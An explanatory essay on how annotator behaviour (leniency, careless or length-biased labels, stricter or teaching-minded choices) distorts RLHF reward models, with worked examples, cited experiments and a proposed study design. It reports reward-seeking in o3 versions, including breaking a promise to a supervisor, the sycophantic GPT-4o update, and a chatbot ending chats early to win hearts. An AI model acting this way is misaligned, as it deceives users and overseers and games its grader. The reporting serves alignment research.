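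In a poll by Writer, a company that sells AI, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, 29% of employees said they deliberately undermine their employer's AI strategy, according to the Swedish news article *Anställda saboterar företagets AI* (Colliander, 2026). This could include just ignoring a new tool, so the figure does not measure how many people give an AI bad training data.

Cullen and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why holding back can be rational. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a worker produces $100 of value a day, and the firm would produce nothing in that job without them. If the worker and the firm split the gain equally, the worker earns $50. Now suppose the firm records the work and trains an AI that can produce $40 a day alone. The worker now adds only $60 to what the firm could produce anyway, so an equal split gives them $30. A worker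 who expects this has a reason to reveal less, even though the firm gets a worse AI and perhaps less work in the meantime.

Gans and Landry (2026), in *Training Your Replacement*, model workers who keep doing their jobs well but leave the AI little to learn from. For example, they might deal with customers on channels the firm does not record, or leave unusual cases unlabelled. In the model, a large enough bonus for completing the training removes the reason to obstruct it, provided workers trust the firm to pay. The paper is theoretical, and Gans and Landry did not measure how often workers obstruct training.

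In April 2026, Meta installed software that recorded employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train AI systems. Meta was cutting about 10% of its workforce at the time, and many employees believed that the data would train their replacements. More than 1,600 signed a petition asking Meta to cancel the programme or make it optional, and by June the company had scaled it back. The employees resisted openly, but their protest is not evidence that they secretly spoiled the data.

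An ongoing field experiment may soon provide better evidence. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes a consulting firm that invited about 5,000 employees to train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half the employees can earn recognition and career advancement for the agents they create, and can keep some of the intellectual property if they leave. The researchers will measure who signs up, and hope to measure how much time and effort they put in. The results could show whether rewards make people more willing to teach an AI, but not whether people are more willing to teach a human colleague than an AI, because the employees train only AI agents.

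## Which of these differences end up in a reward model?

Annotators who hurry, soften a verdict, or reject an offer in order to set an example all produce data that looks ordinary. The method developers usually use to turn this data into scores removes some of these distortions and preserves others.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the chance that someone will prefer answer A to answer B:

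chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two answers to the same question, and e is a constant, about 2.718. This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by 1 point, 88% if it leads by 2, and 98% if it leads by 4.

In a reward model, the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, adding the same number to every score changes none of these chances. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

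To fit the model, developers start with a network whose scores are more or less arbitrary. For each pair in the data, they calculate the probability the network gave to the annotator's choice. They then adjust the network to maximise the average logarithm of these probabilities, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. If the network scores A 2 points higher than B, the penalty is 0.13 if the annotator chooses A and 2.13 if the annotator chooses B.

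Suppose 88 of 100 annotators choose A. A lead of 2 then gives about the lowest total penalty, because a larger lead would cost more on the 12 dissenters than it saved on the other 88. Running the formula backwards gives the lead that fits best:

fitted difference = ln(share who chose A ÷ share who chose B)

Here that is ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12), or about 2. Developers rarely ask 100 people about the same pair, but the network gives similar answers similar scores, so a similar averaging happens across the whole dataset.

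In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this method to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips lasting a second or two each, taking three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

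The formula assumes that people disagree only because two answers are close in quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends treating it as an approximation of a more complex process. Choices depart from the formula when people are being kind, are careless or have changed their standards, and these departures affect the reward model differently.

### Kindness to both answers, or to one

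Suppose answer A deserves 4 stars and answer B deserves 2, but a lenient annotator gives each an extra star. The ratings become 5 and 3, and the annotator still prefers A by the same amount. In the formula, a bonus *b* for both answers cancels out:

(r(A) + b) − (r(B) + b) = r(A) − r(B)

If people are simply more generous to machines than to each other, a reward model trained on comparisons will not pick this up, because the extra generosity raises the ratings of both responses equally. This holds even if the amount varies between annotators or questions, since each comparison involves only one person and one question.

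If people are lenient and rate every answer one star too high, a model trained to predict their ratings would learn to do the same. The answers would stay in the same order, but the higher ratings could affect the developer's decisions. For example, if the developer trains the chatbot to imitate every answer with at least 4 stars, that would include answers that deserve only 3.

The overall level of the scores can also matter when software adds up rewards over many steps. The virtual dogs, for example, could earn more praise by walking in circles than by going home. Comparisons don't determine this level, so Christiano and colleagues shifted their scores to average zero. A chatbot usually gets a single score at the end of its answer, so it can't collect extra reward by taking more steps.

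Leniency does not always cancel out when developers compare answers. On a five-star scale, adding a star to a 4 and a 5 makes both 5s, so the difference disappears. Developers may also build pairs from ratings by different people. Suppose a chatbot user gives 5 stars to an answer that deserves 3, while an annotator working on a separate page accurately gives 4 stars to another answer to the same question. Pairing these ratings ranks the worse answer higher.

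People may also judge some answers more kindly than others. Suppose A is better by 1 point, but B includes an apology for any mistakes, and annotators reward the apology with 1.5 points. B now leads by 0.5, and the share of annotators who choose A falls from 73% to 38%. If this happens across many pairs, the reward model learns to add 1.5 points for an apology, and the chatbot can raise its score by apologising more.

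Annotators might also inflate scores only for weak answers, much as the evaluators softened their comments on weak essays but not on good ones. If annotators raise a weak answer from 1 point to 2 but leave a strong one at 4, the difference shrinks from 3 to 2 and expected agreement falls from 95% to 88%. The reward model still ranks the strong answer higher, but it gives the weak one too high a score.

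### Careless labels

Suppose A is 2 points better than B, so careful annotators choose it 88% of the time. In this invented dataset, however, 30% of the labels are coin flips by people who did not read the answers. The share who choose A is then:

(0.7 × 88%) + (0.3 × 50%) ≈ 77%

The fitted difference falls from 2 to about 1.19, but A still scores higher. The better answer will score higher in any pair where careful annotators prefer it, because random choices can pull its share of the votes towards 50% but not past it.

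Coin-flip labels shrink large differences more than small ones. If 30% of labels are coin flips, at most 85% of labels will favor the better answer, however bad the other one is. A true difference of 4 therefore shrinks to 1.64, only a little more than the 1.19 for a true difference of 2. A reward model trained on these labels would score a disastrous answer not much lower than a poor one.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make some mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. How well this works depends on how accurate the 10% figure is. If people actually answered at random 30% of the time, the correction would raise the fitted difference in the example from 1.19 to 1.36, still well short of the true value of 2.

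Annotators can also look at every pair but be less sensitive to differences in quality. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) models this by dividing all score differences by the same number. If the noise doubles, every difference halves, and a pair that people labeled correctly 90% of the time is now labeled correctly only 75% of the time. Because all the differences shrink by the same factor, a developer could in principle repair the scores by doubling them, which would not work if annotators had labeled some pairs by coin flip.

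Experiments with real reward models also show that they tolerate a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports how models did on a standard test after training with different shares of random labels. On this test, guessing would score about 0.5:

| Random labels | Average score | Safety questions | Difficult chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.885 | 0.678 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.878 | 0.636 |
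| 75% | 0.722 | 0.743 | 0.548 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.441 |

Even when half the labels were random, the reward model learned most of what it could about safety. Its accuracy on difficult chat questions, where good and bad answers are presumably harder to tell apart, was lower to begin with and fell close to chance with fewer random labels.

More data can make up for random labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from those of a perfectly consistent judge. Learning followed the same general trend as with perfect labels, though less closely, and the researchers suspect that learning from noisy labels needs more comparisons. By a rough calculation, if 30% of the labels comparing two nearly equal answers are coin flips, the signal falls to 70% of its strength, and a developer needs about twice as many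 labels to be equally sure which answer is better (1 ÷ 0.7² ≈ 2).

But developers may not notice that they need more. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers reversed 10% of the labels in a large set of human comparisons. This introduces about as many errors as replacing 20% of the labels with random ones, since half of the random labels would be right. The model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points, although the differences between its scores shrank noticeably. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably conclude that the annotators were doing fine.

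Coin-flip labels can also make a reward model rank answers in the wrong order if annotators are careless about some qualities but not others. Checking a fact, for example, takes longer than noticing a friendly tone. Suppose accuracy is worth 2 points and friendliness 1.5, and the model learns the value of each from pairs that differ only in that quality. If 30% of the accuracy labels are coin flips, the learned value of accuracy falls to 1.19, while that of friendliness stays at 1.5. The model then scores a friendly wrong answer above a curt right one, although no annotator preferred the wrong answer.

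The choice of pairs matters too. Suppose A is 2 points better than B, and B is 2 points better than C. If people choose at random 30% of the time, comparing A with B and B with C gives differences of 1.19 each, which puts A about 2.4 points above C. Comparing A with C directly gives 1.64. No set of scores fits all three results, so the fitted scores depend on which pairs the developer asked about most. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that whenever people's choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting scores depend on how developers sample the answers.

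### When hurried annotators follow a cue

Annotators in a hurry probably pick the answer that looks better at a glance rather than choosing at random. It may look better because it is longer or sounds more certain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that people label under time pressure and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

In another invented dataset, 30% of the labels come from people who always choose the longer answer. The table shows what happens when the better answer is the shorter one:

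| True lead of the better answer | Fitted lead with 30% coin flips | Fitted lead if 30% choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 1.64 | 0.79 |

Any short answer with a true lead of less than about 0.9 points now loses to a longer, worse one. More labels from the same annotators would only make the developer more certain of the wrong order, whereas extra data helps recover the right order when the errors are coin flips.

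In *Aligning to Illusions*, a reward model trained on pure noise also ranked answers by length, so some preference for length can arise without influence from annotators. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a model trained only on random labels scored 0.668 on reasoning questions, where guessing would score about 0.5. It could not have learned this from the labels, so it may also have relied on some superficial feature of the answers.

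This makes it hard to say how much of a chatbot's wordiness comes from its human teachers. It is harder still when annotators ask another chatbot to choose for them, because their choices then reflect the cues that chatbot favours. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore simulates random errors separately from errors that depend on a feature of the answer.

A cue such as answer length also does more damage than random rating errors once the chatbot starts training for high scores, because the chatbot can easily write longer answers but can't control which answers the random errors favor.

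### A stricter standard

Annotators who read every word and are entirely consistent can still give different answers than they normally would. The people who rejected more unfair offers when they knew they were training an AI may be an example.

A formula from economics shows what a reward model might learn from them. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that people care about their own money but dislike having less than others. (The full formula also covers the discomfort of having more.) For someone who gets the smaller share:

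value of an offer = own share − a × (other person's share − own share)

The number *a* is how much the person dislikes being behind. Rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, so its value is 0, and the person should accept any offer worth more than that. An offer of $3 out of $10 leaves $7 for the other player:

- If a = 0.5, the offer is worth 3 − 0.5 × (7 − 3) = 1, and the person accepts.
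- If a = 1, it is worth 3 − 1 × (7 − 3) = −1, and the person rejects.

Rejecting the offer costs the person $3 and the other player $7, so the other player loses $2.33 for each dollar the person gives up. Someone with a = 0.5 would give up a dollar only if the other player lost at least $3, while someone with a = 1 would do it if the other player lost at least $2.

A person's *a* might be 0.5 in everyday life, but they might behave as if it were 1 when training an AI. Their lowest acceptable offer would then rise from $2.50 to $3.33. If offers come in whole dollars, this changes only their answer to the $3 offer. But an AI that learned from the training answers and later bargained for this person would turn down $3 that the person would have accepted.

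Mixing data from both settings doesn't solve the problem. The comparison formula gives a 73% chance that people accept the $3 offer in everyday life and a 27% chance that they accept it when training an AI. If each setting supplies half the data, the average is 50%, and the reward model assigns equal reward to accepting and rejecting the offer, even though people have a clear preference in each setting.

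Attention checks would not catch this, because the annotators are paying attention. These values of *a* are only illustrations, because Treiman and colleagues measured how often people rejected unfair offers, not how much they disliked being behind.

### Is the stricter standard a mistake?

If people sincerely want AI to be fairer than they are, a reward model that learns the stricter standard is working well. Someone who eats biscuits every afternoon may still want a meal-planning app to leave biscuits out. A choice that could affect many strangers also deserves more thought than one about 15 cents, so people may think more carefully about their answers during training.

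In an article from the researchers' university, Washington University in St. Louis, Wouter Kool says that people who expected to meet their AI again were thinking about the consequences of their choices. Lauren Treiman told the university that the apparent wish to make AI fair "is encouraging".

But Treiman's team has also argued that such choices can pass on human biases. They regard the intuitive rejections in their 2025 experiments as a problem for AI meant to make optimal decisions.

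An intuitive choice isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Someone can refuse a bribe without stopping to think and still defend the refusal years later. And an AI that plays the ultimatum game "optimally" accepts almost any offer, and many people would not want it to, even after thinking it over.

Sincere feedback also has limits. Treiman and colleagues point out that people disagree about what is fair in harder cases, such as who should get a donated kidney. Some would prioritize the patient who has waited longest, while others would prioritize based on age or urgency. They also warn that doctors might train an AI to confirm their own diagnoses. Those doctors could be sincere and still make the AI less useful.

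People may also have no single true standard for training to distort. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single scale of value can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* argues that essentially none of these conditions hold for the data used to train chatbots. People's preferences change as they label and depend on how the question is framed.

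That goes too far if it means that every answer is as good as any other. Whether the stricter standard is an error depends largely on what the AI is for. If the AI is supposed to predict what people will accept, or to make everyday decisions for someone, learning a standard they don't use is an error, however admirable the standard. If it will set terms for other people, such as how to divide shifts among staff, the stricter standard may be the better one to learn, provided people would stand by it. Researchers could test this by showing people their answers from both settings and asking which ones the AI should follow.

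### When a choice is also a lesson

A person can reject the $3 offer without any change in *a*. If *a* stays at 0.5, accepting is worth 1, but a person who values teaching the AI a lesson at 1.5 does better by rejecting. The data would look the same if the person had come to dislike being behind more, but someone who rejects to teach would accept $3 again once there was nobody to teach.

A developer has to decide whether to take such choices at face value. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied this problem for demonstrations. A "literal" person does what is best, while a "pedagogic" person does whatever best teaches the learner what that is. A robot can be designed to assume either, and the assumption may be wrong.

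In one of their examples, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. It starts with the information that the pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

Suppose the robot initially assigns a 50% chance that grass is allowed, then observes the person using the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal lowers its estimate to one in three, because the person would have used the pavement half the time if grass were allowed and every time if it were not. A robot that assumes the person is teaching concludes that grass is definitely forbidden. This second robot has learned a rule that may not exist if the person was just walking, while the first is only less certain than it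 could be if the person was teaching.

Milli and Dragan proved that this pattern is general when the person and the robot share the same goal. A literal robot with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The proof takes three steps:

1. With a pedagogic person, a literal robot does at least as well as it would with a literal person, because the person is trying to help it.
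2. With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as any other robot, because its assumption is right.
3. The pedagogic robot is one of those other robots, so it can't do better with a literal person than the literal robot does with a pedagogic one.

They then tested both assumptions on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or took away points, which made eight possible sets of rules. Half the people earned points only for their own moves. The other half knew that another person would learn from their demonstration, and also earned that learner's points. This second group tended to visit several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth over them.

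As expected, software did worse when it assumed that people were teaching and they weren't than when it took people literally and they were teaching. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, literal software did slightly better than software that assumed teaching, though this difference was not significant. One reason seems to be that only 70% of the people who were trying to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one, whereas 90% of the others fitted the literal model better. Simulations suggested that this mixture explains only part of the result.

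Reward models are usually fitted literally, with every choice treated as a judgment of which of two answers is better. Milli and Dragan's results are a reason not to abandon this approach too quickly. If a developer assumes that everyone who rejects $3 is teaching, and lowers *a* from 1 to 0.5 to correct for this, the AI would make unfair offers to people who really mind being behind.

But the proof assumes that a teacher's efforts don't harm a literal learner, which isn't always true. People's well-meant praise led the virtual dogs to go in circles. In the ultimatum game, rejecting $3 to set an example would also mislead a literal AI that was trying to learn what the person normally accepts. And people in the tile experiment believed they were teaching another person, so the experiment doesn't show how pedagogic people are with machines.

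### When the learner tries to please the grader

The harm these errors do also depends on what the AI system learns from its scores. It may learn to do what people want, with some bad habits where the scores were wrong. Or it may learn to work out what its grader (the reward model, or whatever else scores its output) rewards and do that. These outcomes are hard to tell apart because the system behaves the same way in both as long as the grader rewards what people want.

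In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated what a grader rewards from what users prefer. They made two copies of a language model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of writing code and users who prefer another. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

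Suppose the first copy uses the first style in 70% of its programs and the second copy uses it in 30%. That gap of 40 percentage points would be evidence that the model followed the grader. If the model followed its users instead, the gap would be negative. Both copies had read about both styles, so familiarity with one style could not explain the difference.

The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its training, before any safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. When the documents pitted users against developers and left out the grader, the results changed much less over training.

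They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, report how often it broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
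|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model like the later version could turn a small error in a reward model into a large one. Suppose hurried annotators have taught the reward model to favour long answers. A chatbot that mainly tries to help may become rather wordy, but it will probably still give a one-sentence answer to someone who asks for one. A chatbot that tries to score well with the grader may write a page anyway if it predicts the grader prefers long answers. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray note mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered "4".

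If raters are equally lenient toward every answer or choose between answers at random, such a chatbot has little to exploit, because nothing it writes can increase the bonus or affect the random choice. It can exploit extra points for length, confidence or apologies, since it can add these to almost any answer. It might also apply the stricter standard that people used while training it, even when a user asks it to accept any offer above zero.

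In these experiments, the researchers invented the grader's preferences instead of drawing on the habits of real annotators, and the training run was aimed at capabilities. They tested versions of o3 without the safety training that might have made them less likely to cater to a grader. The size of the trend also varied between tests.

The same tendency can produce good behaviour if the grader rewards it. The later version of o3 broke its promise less often than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a model which is honest only because honesty is rewarded has no reason to be honest once it believes that nobody is grading it.

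## Can developers measure or correct the difference?

A developer could train one reward model on feedback people give each other and another on feedback they give machines, then compare the two. Both kinds of data already exist, but they differ in so many ways that the comparison would show little about the effect of raters' beliefs.

### Votes, paid comparisons and live chats

Stanford researchers built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) from Reddit users' votes on each other's comments. It contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 forums on subjects such as cooking, physics and legal advice. Older comments collect more votes because more people see them, so the researchers used a pair only if the newer comment had the higher score. They treat the newer comment as the more helpful one.

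Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data come from paid workers who chatted with a language model and chose between two of its replies. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that the dataset has 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Developers can also collect feedback from ordinary users during live chats.

| | Reddit votes | Anthropic's paid comparisons | Live chats |
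|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the replies? | People | An AI system | An AI system |
| Who judges them? | Many readers, who can see the current score | One paid worker | The person who asked |
| What counts as a judgement? | A higher score in less time | A choice between two replies | A complaint, a thank-you or a reaction button |
| Did raters expect an AI to learn from them? | Probably not | Probably | Unclear |

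Stanford trained a reward model called SteamSHP-XL on both the Reddit votes and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. It picked the preferred reply in 72.8% of all test pairs and 73.1% of Anthropic's pairs, according to ATYUN's *SteamSHP flan t5 xl*, a copy of the model's documentation. One model can therefore fit both kinds of judgement, but this doesn't show that what a model learns from one applies to the other.

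*RewardBench* (2024) tested SteamSHP-XL and a model trained on Anthropic's data, using the same new questions for both. Both did well on ordinary chat (85.5% and 81.8%) and worse than guessing on difficult chat (36.8% and 37.3%). Adding Reddit votes to the training data seems to have made little difference, although the two models also started from different networks. Meta's broader test for *Llama 2* (2023) included both Anthropic's data and SHP. Meta's reward models did best on Meta's test sets, as the company expected, because those sets contained replies from its own chatbot.

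A reward model trained on Reddit votes could do badly on Anthropic's comparisons simply because the subject matter differs. Stanford warns that a model trained on votes about cooking does poorly on votes about cars, even though Reddit users wrote and judged the comments in both cases. Reddit users are also disproportionately male and from developed, English-speaking countries, and comments with high scores tend to attract more votes.

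Raters' preferences can differ between datasets even when all the raters are judging AI. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three such datasets. One came from Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Another was PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' replies (*PRISM-X*, 2026). Arena's users did not seem to favour polite replies, while the raters in the other two datasets did. Bold or italic text was relevant to 60% of the Arena comparisons but only 2% of those in PRISM, probably because PRISM concentrates on questions about values. A similar gap between Reddit votes and Anthropic's data could therefore have causes other than beliefs about the learner.

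### What users tell chatbots in passing

People rarely give chatbots positive feedback. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations whose users got free access in return for sharing them. About 82% of the messages contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

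For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in the second message of 30 of them. They counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback, which probably explains much of the gap. The amount of feedback found in a chat log therefore depends heavily on how feedback is defined.

A user's silence is also ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes a reply but doesn't copy it. Some replies attract more reactions than others, so a developer who treats silence as dislike would train the chatbot to write replies that get reactions.

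Even praise can mislead developers. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users praised the chatbot for going along with requests it should have refused.

Complaints about justified refusals are rare, but they can greatly distort a reward model. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on about 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat, after correcting 572 labels (about one in 325) where users had complained about a justified refusal. In tests with harmful requests, the model correctly scored the refusal higher 90.4% of the time. Without the corrections, this fell to 28.5%, although the model scored the helpful answer higher for 97.0% of harmless requests, instead of 72.0%. Reward models can tolerate far more random errors than that, but these errors all penalized justified refusals.

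The larger version of this model also predicted other people's choices fairly well. It was right on 62.5% of a separate set of human comparisons, while eight reward models trained on comparisons scored between 59.2% and 64.6%. It beat all eight on a hard test for catching models that favour superficial style. Perhaps users who need a correct answer are less impressed by a long one. But Peng and colleagues also started from a newer network and used a language model to convert the users' messages into scores, so some of the judgement was not the users' own.

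Researchers disagree about whether complaints make good training material. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch, and trained small chatbots on the rewrites. For one chatbot trained on WildChat, using the complaints raised its score on short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its score on longer, harder ones from 28.0 to 23.4. The researchers suggest that a chatbot trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

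*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that users' complaints look unhelpful only because AI judges overlook the improvements they lead to. The researchers had two models revise 1,000 replies from real chats, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%. When only the revision based on the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

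However, another AI judge rated which problems were fixed. On the real chats, its ratings agreed only weakly with a human check (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much higher (0.81) on replies where the researchers had planted errors, and feedback helped there too. Complaints probably help models revise a reply, but the exact figures for real chats are unreliable. The experiment also did not test whether training on complaints makes a better chatbot.

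Meta used live feedback on a much larger scale. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies users would give a heart. About 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers combined this model with reward models for helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' comparisons. When they gave hearts the most weight, the share of replies that got a heart rose by 28%, but the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of replies, up from 0.72%, because users often give hearts at the end of a conversation and the chatbot had learned to end conversations early.

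### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI thinks the update's changes to how the model used memory and recent data may also have contributed. The account gives no results from removing one change at a time, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

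Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. None of the tests measured flattery. The company's trials also rely partly on thumbs ratings, so a model that earned approval by flattering people would tend to pass.

OpenAI acknowledged in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, went further and called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

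The episode is a good reason to be careful with live feedback, but it is not evidence that people rate machines differently from how they rate other people. Users rated only a machine, and they might have rated a flattering colleague just as favorably.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

To isolate the effect of raters' beliefs, researchers would need everyone to judge the same replies. Suppose participants repeatedly choose the better of two answers to a customer's question. Their instructions contain three statements, and the researchers randomise each one separately:

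| What participants hear about | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The author of both answers | A trainee wrote them | An AI wrote them |
| The learner who will answer customers in future | A trainee | An AI |
| The use of their choices | They will train that learner | They will only go into a report |

This makes eight groups. The experiments with author labels covered only the first row. Treiman's first experiment varied whether an AI would learn from people's choices, but had no human learner. The most important comparison is between people who think they are teaching a human trainee and people who think they are training an AI. If the same difference appears when the choices only go into a report, then it comes from the mention of an AI rather than from the teaching.

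Researchers could tell participants the truth about the learner and how the choices will be used if they gave the choices to real trainees and a real AI system. This might reduce the disbelief that affected nearly half the people Morris and Maes told about a human assistant. It would be harder to tell the truth about who wrote the answers, because the answers have to be identical. Researchers would probably need to deceive some participants about the author and explain this afterwards.

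The pairs should test particular habits. Pairing a short, correct answer with a long, wrong one could reveal skimming, and pairing answers that differ only in an apology could show how much people value politeness. Participants should also give some answers star ratings, because a comparison doesn't reveal extra kindness towards both answers.

The researchers would then fit one reward model per group, using the same starting network and the same pairs, and have each model score a new set of answers. Even groups given the same instructions would produce slightly different models by chance. To estimate the size of that chance difference, the researchers could repeatedly shuffle participants between groups and refit the models. If the instructions mattered, the difference between the original groups' models should be larger than the difference in nearly all the shuffles.

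### How many judgements would it take?

Suppose 60% of people choose the short, correct answer when they think they are training a person, and 65% do so when they think they are training an AI. In the comparison formula, this means that the short answer's lead grows by about 0.2 points. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of judgements needed in each group is approximately:

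n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power:

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470

The main comparison uses only the four groups whose choices will train a learner. Two have a human learner and two have an AI learner, so each group needs 735 judgements. All eight groups are the same size, so the total is 5,880.

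These judgements must be independent, but they are not if one person makes many of them, because someone who likes short answers will keep choosing them. If each person judges 20 pairs and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.05, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (19 × 0.05) = 1.95. The experiment then needs almost 11,500 judgements, from about 575 people. Han and colleagues ignored this problem and treated each of a million prompts per group as independent. A smaller gain of 9.7% in their tests only just reached significance (p = .034), and might not have reached it if they had accounted for repeated prompts from the same users.

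If 46% of the people told that the learner is human don't believe it and choose as they would for an AI, the difference shrinks from 5 points to 2.7. The researchers would then need about 5,000 independent judgements on each side of the comparison instead of 1,470.

Even that many choices would be too few to train a full reward model from scratch; Peng and colleagues used 186,000 pieces of feedback. But researchers could use a much simpler model that only estimates how much correctness, length and politeness affect people's choices. If the simple models differed between groups, a larger experiment would be worth paying for.

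### What could developers repair?

Developers can try to change how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short routes through a simple game and asked which was better. People can judge a route by its results or by the quality of its decisions. Buying a lottery ticket, for example, is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. A reward model can learn incorrectly if its formula assumes one standard and people use the other.

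The researchers tried to move people towards each standard without changing how many points anything in the game was worth:

| What the researchers did | People per group | Moved people towards judging results? | Moved people towards judging decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant score for each route | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in one game, then tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
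| Changed only the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear effect |

The researchers suspect that judging decisions in a new game was too tiring. Following the assumed standard did not always help either. People trained to judge results did so more consistently, but the reward models that learned from them in the same game did worse than those that learned from untrained people. The groups were very small, and most of the statistical tests compared individual judgements, so a few people's habits could have strongly influenced the findings.

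This kind of training can help when people judge by a different standard from the one the formula assumes. It matters less for a single chatbot reply, where the two standards usually match, than for an AI agent that takes many steps. It does not correct for people's politeness or their wish to set an example. A developer could ask "Which reply do you prefer?" and "Which reply should the AI learn to give?" separately, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test this.

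An easier step is to record exactly what raters were told. *RLHF Book* notes that a reward model also learns the effects of the interface and of how developers framed the comparison. Two papers describe the instructions for Anthropic's harmlessness data differently. According to *COPR* (2023), workers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, while *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says they chose the more harmless one. Both descriptions could fit the same data if someone reversed the labels afterwards, but a developer who misread which reply the labels mark as preferred would train a reward model to prefer harm.

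With good records, developers can compare people who received different instructions, but they can't isolate the effect of an instruction that everyone received or that was only given with a particular task. For example, the two parts of Anthropic's data used different questions and slightly different interfaces, so either could explain a difference between the two parts.

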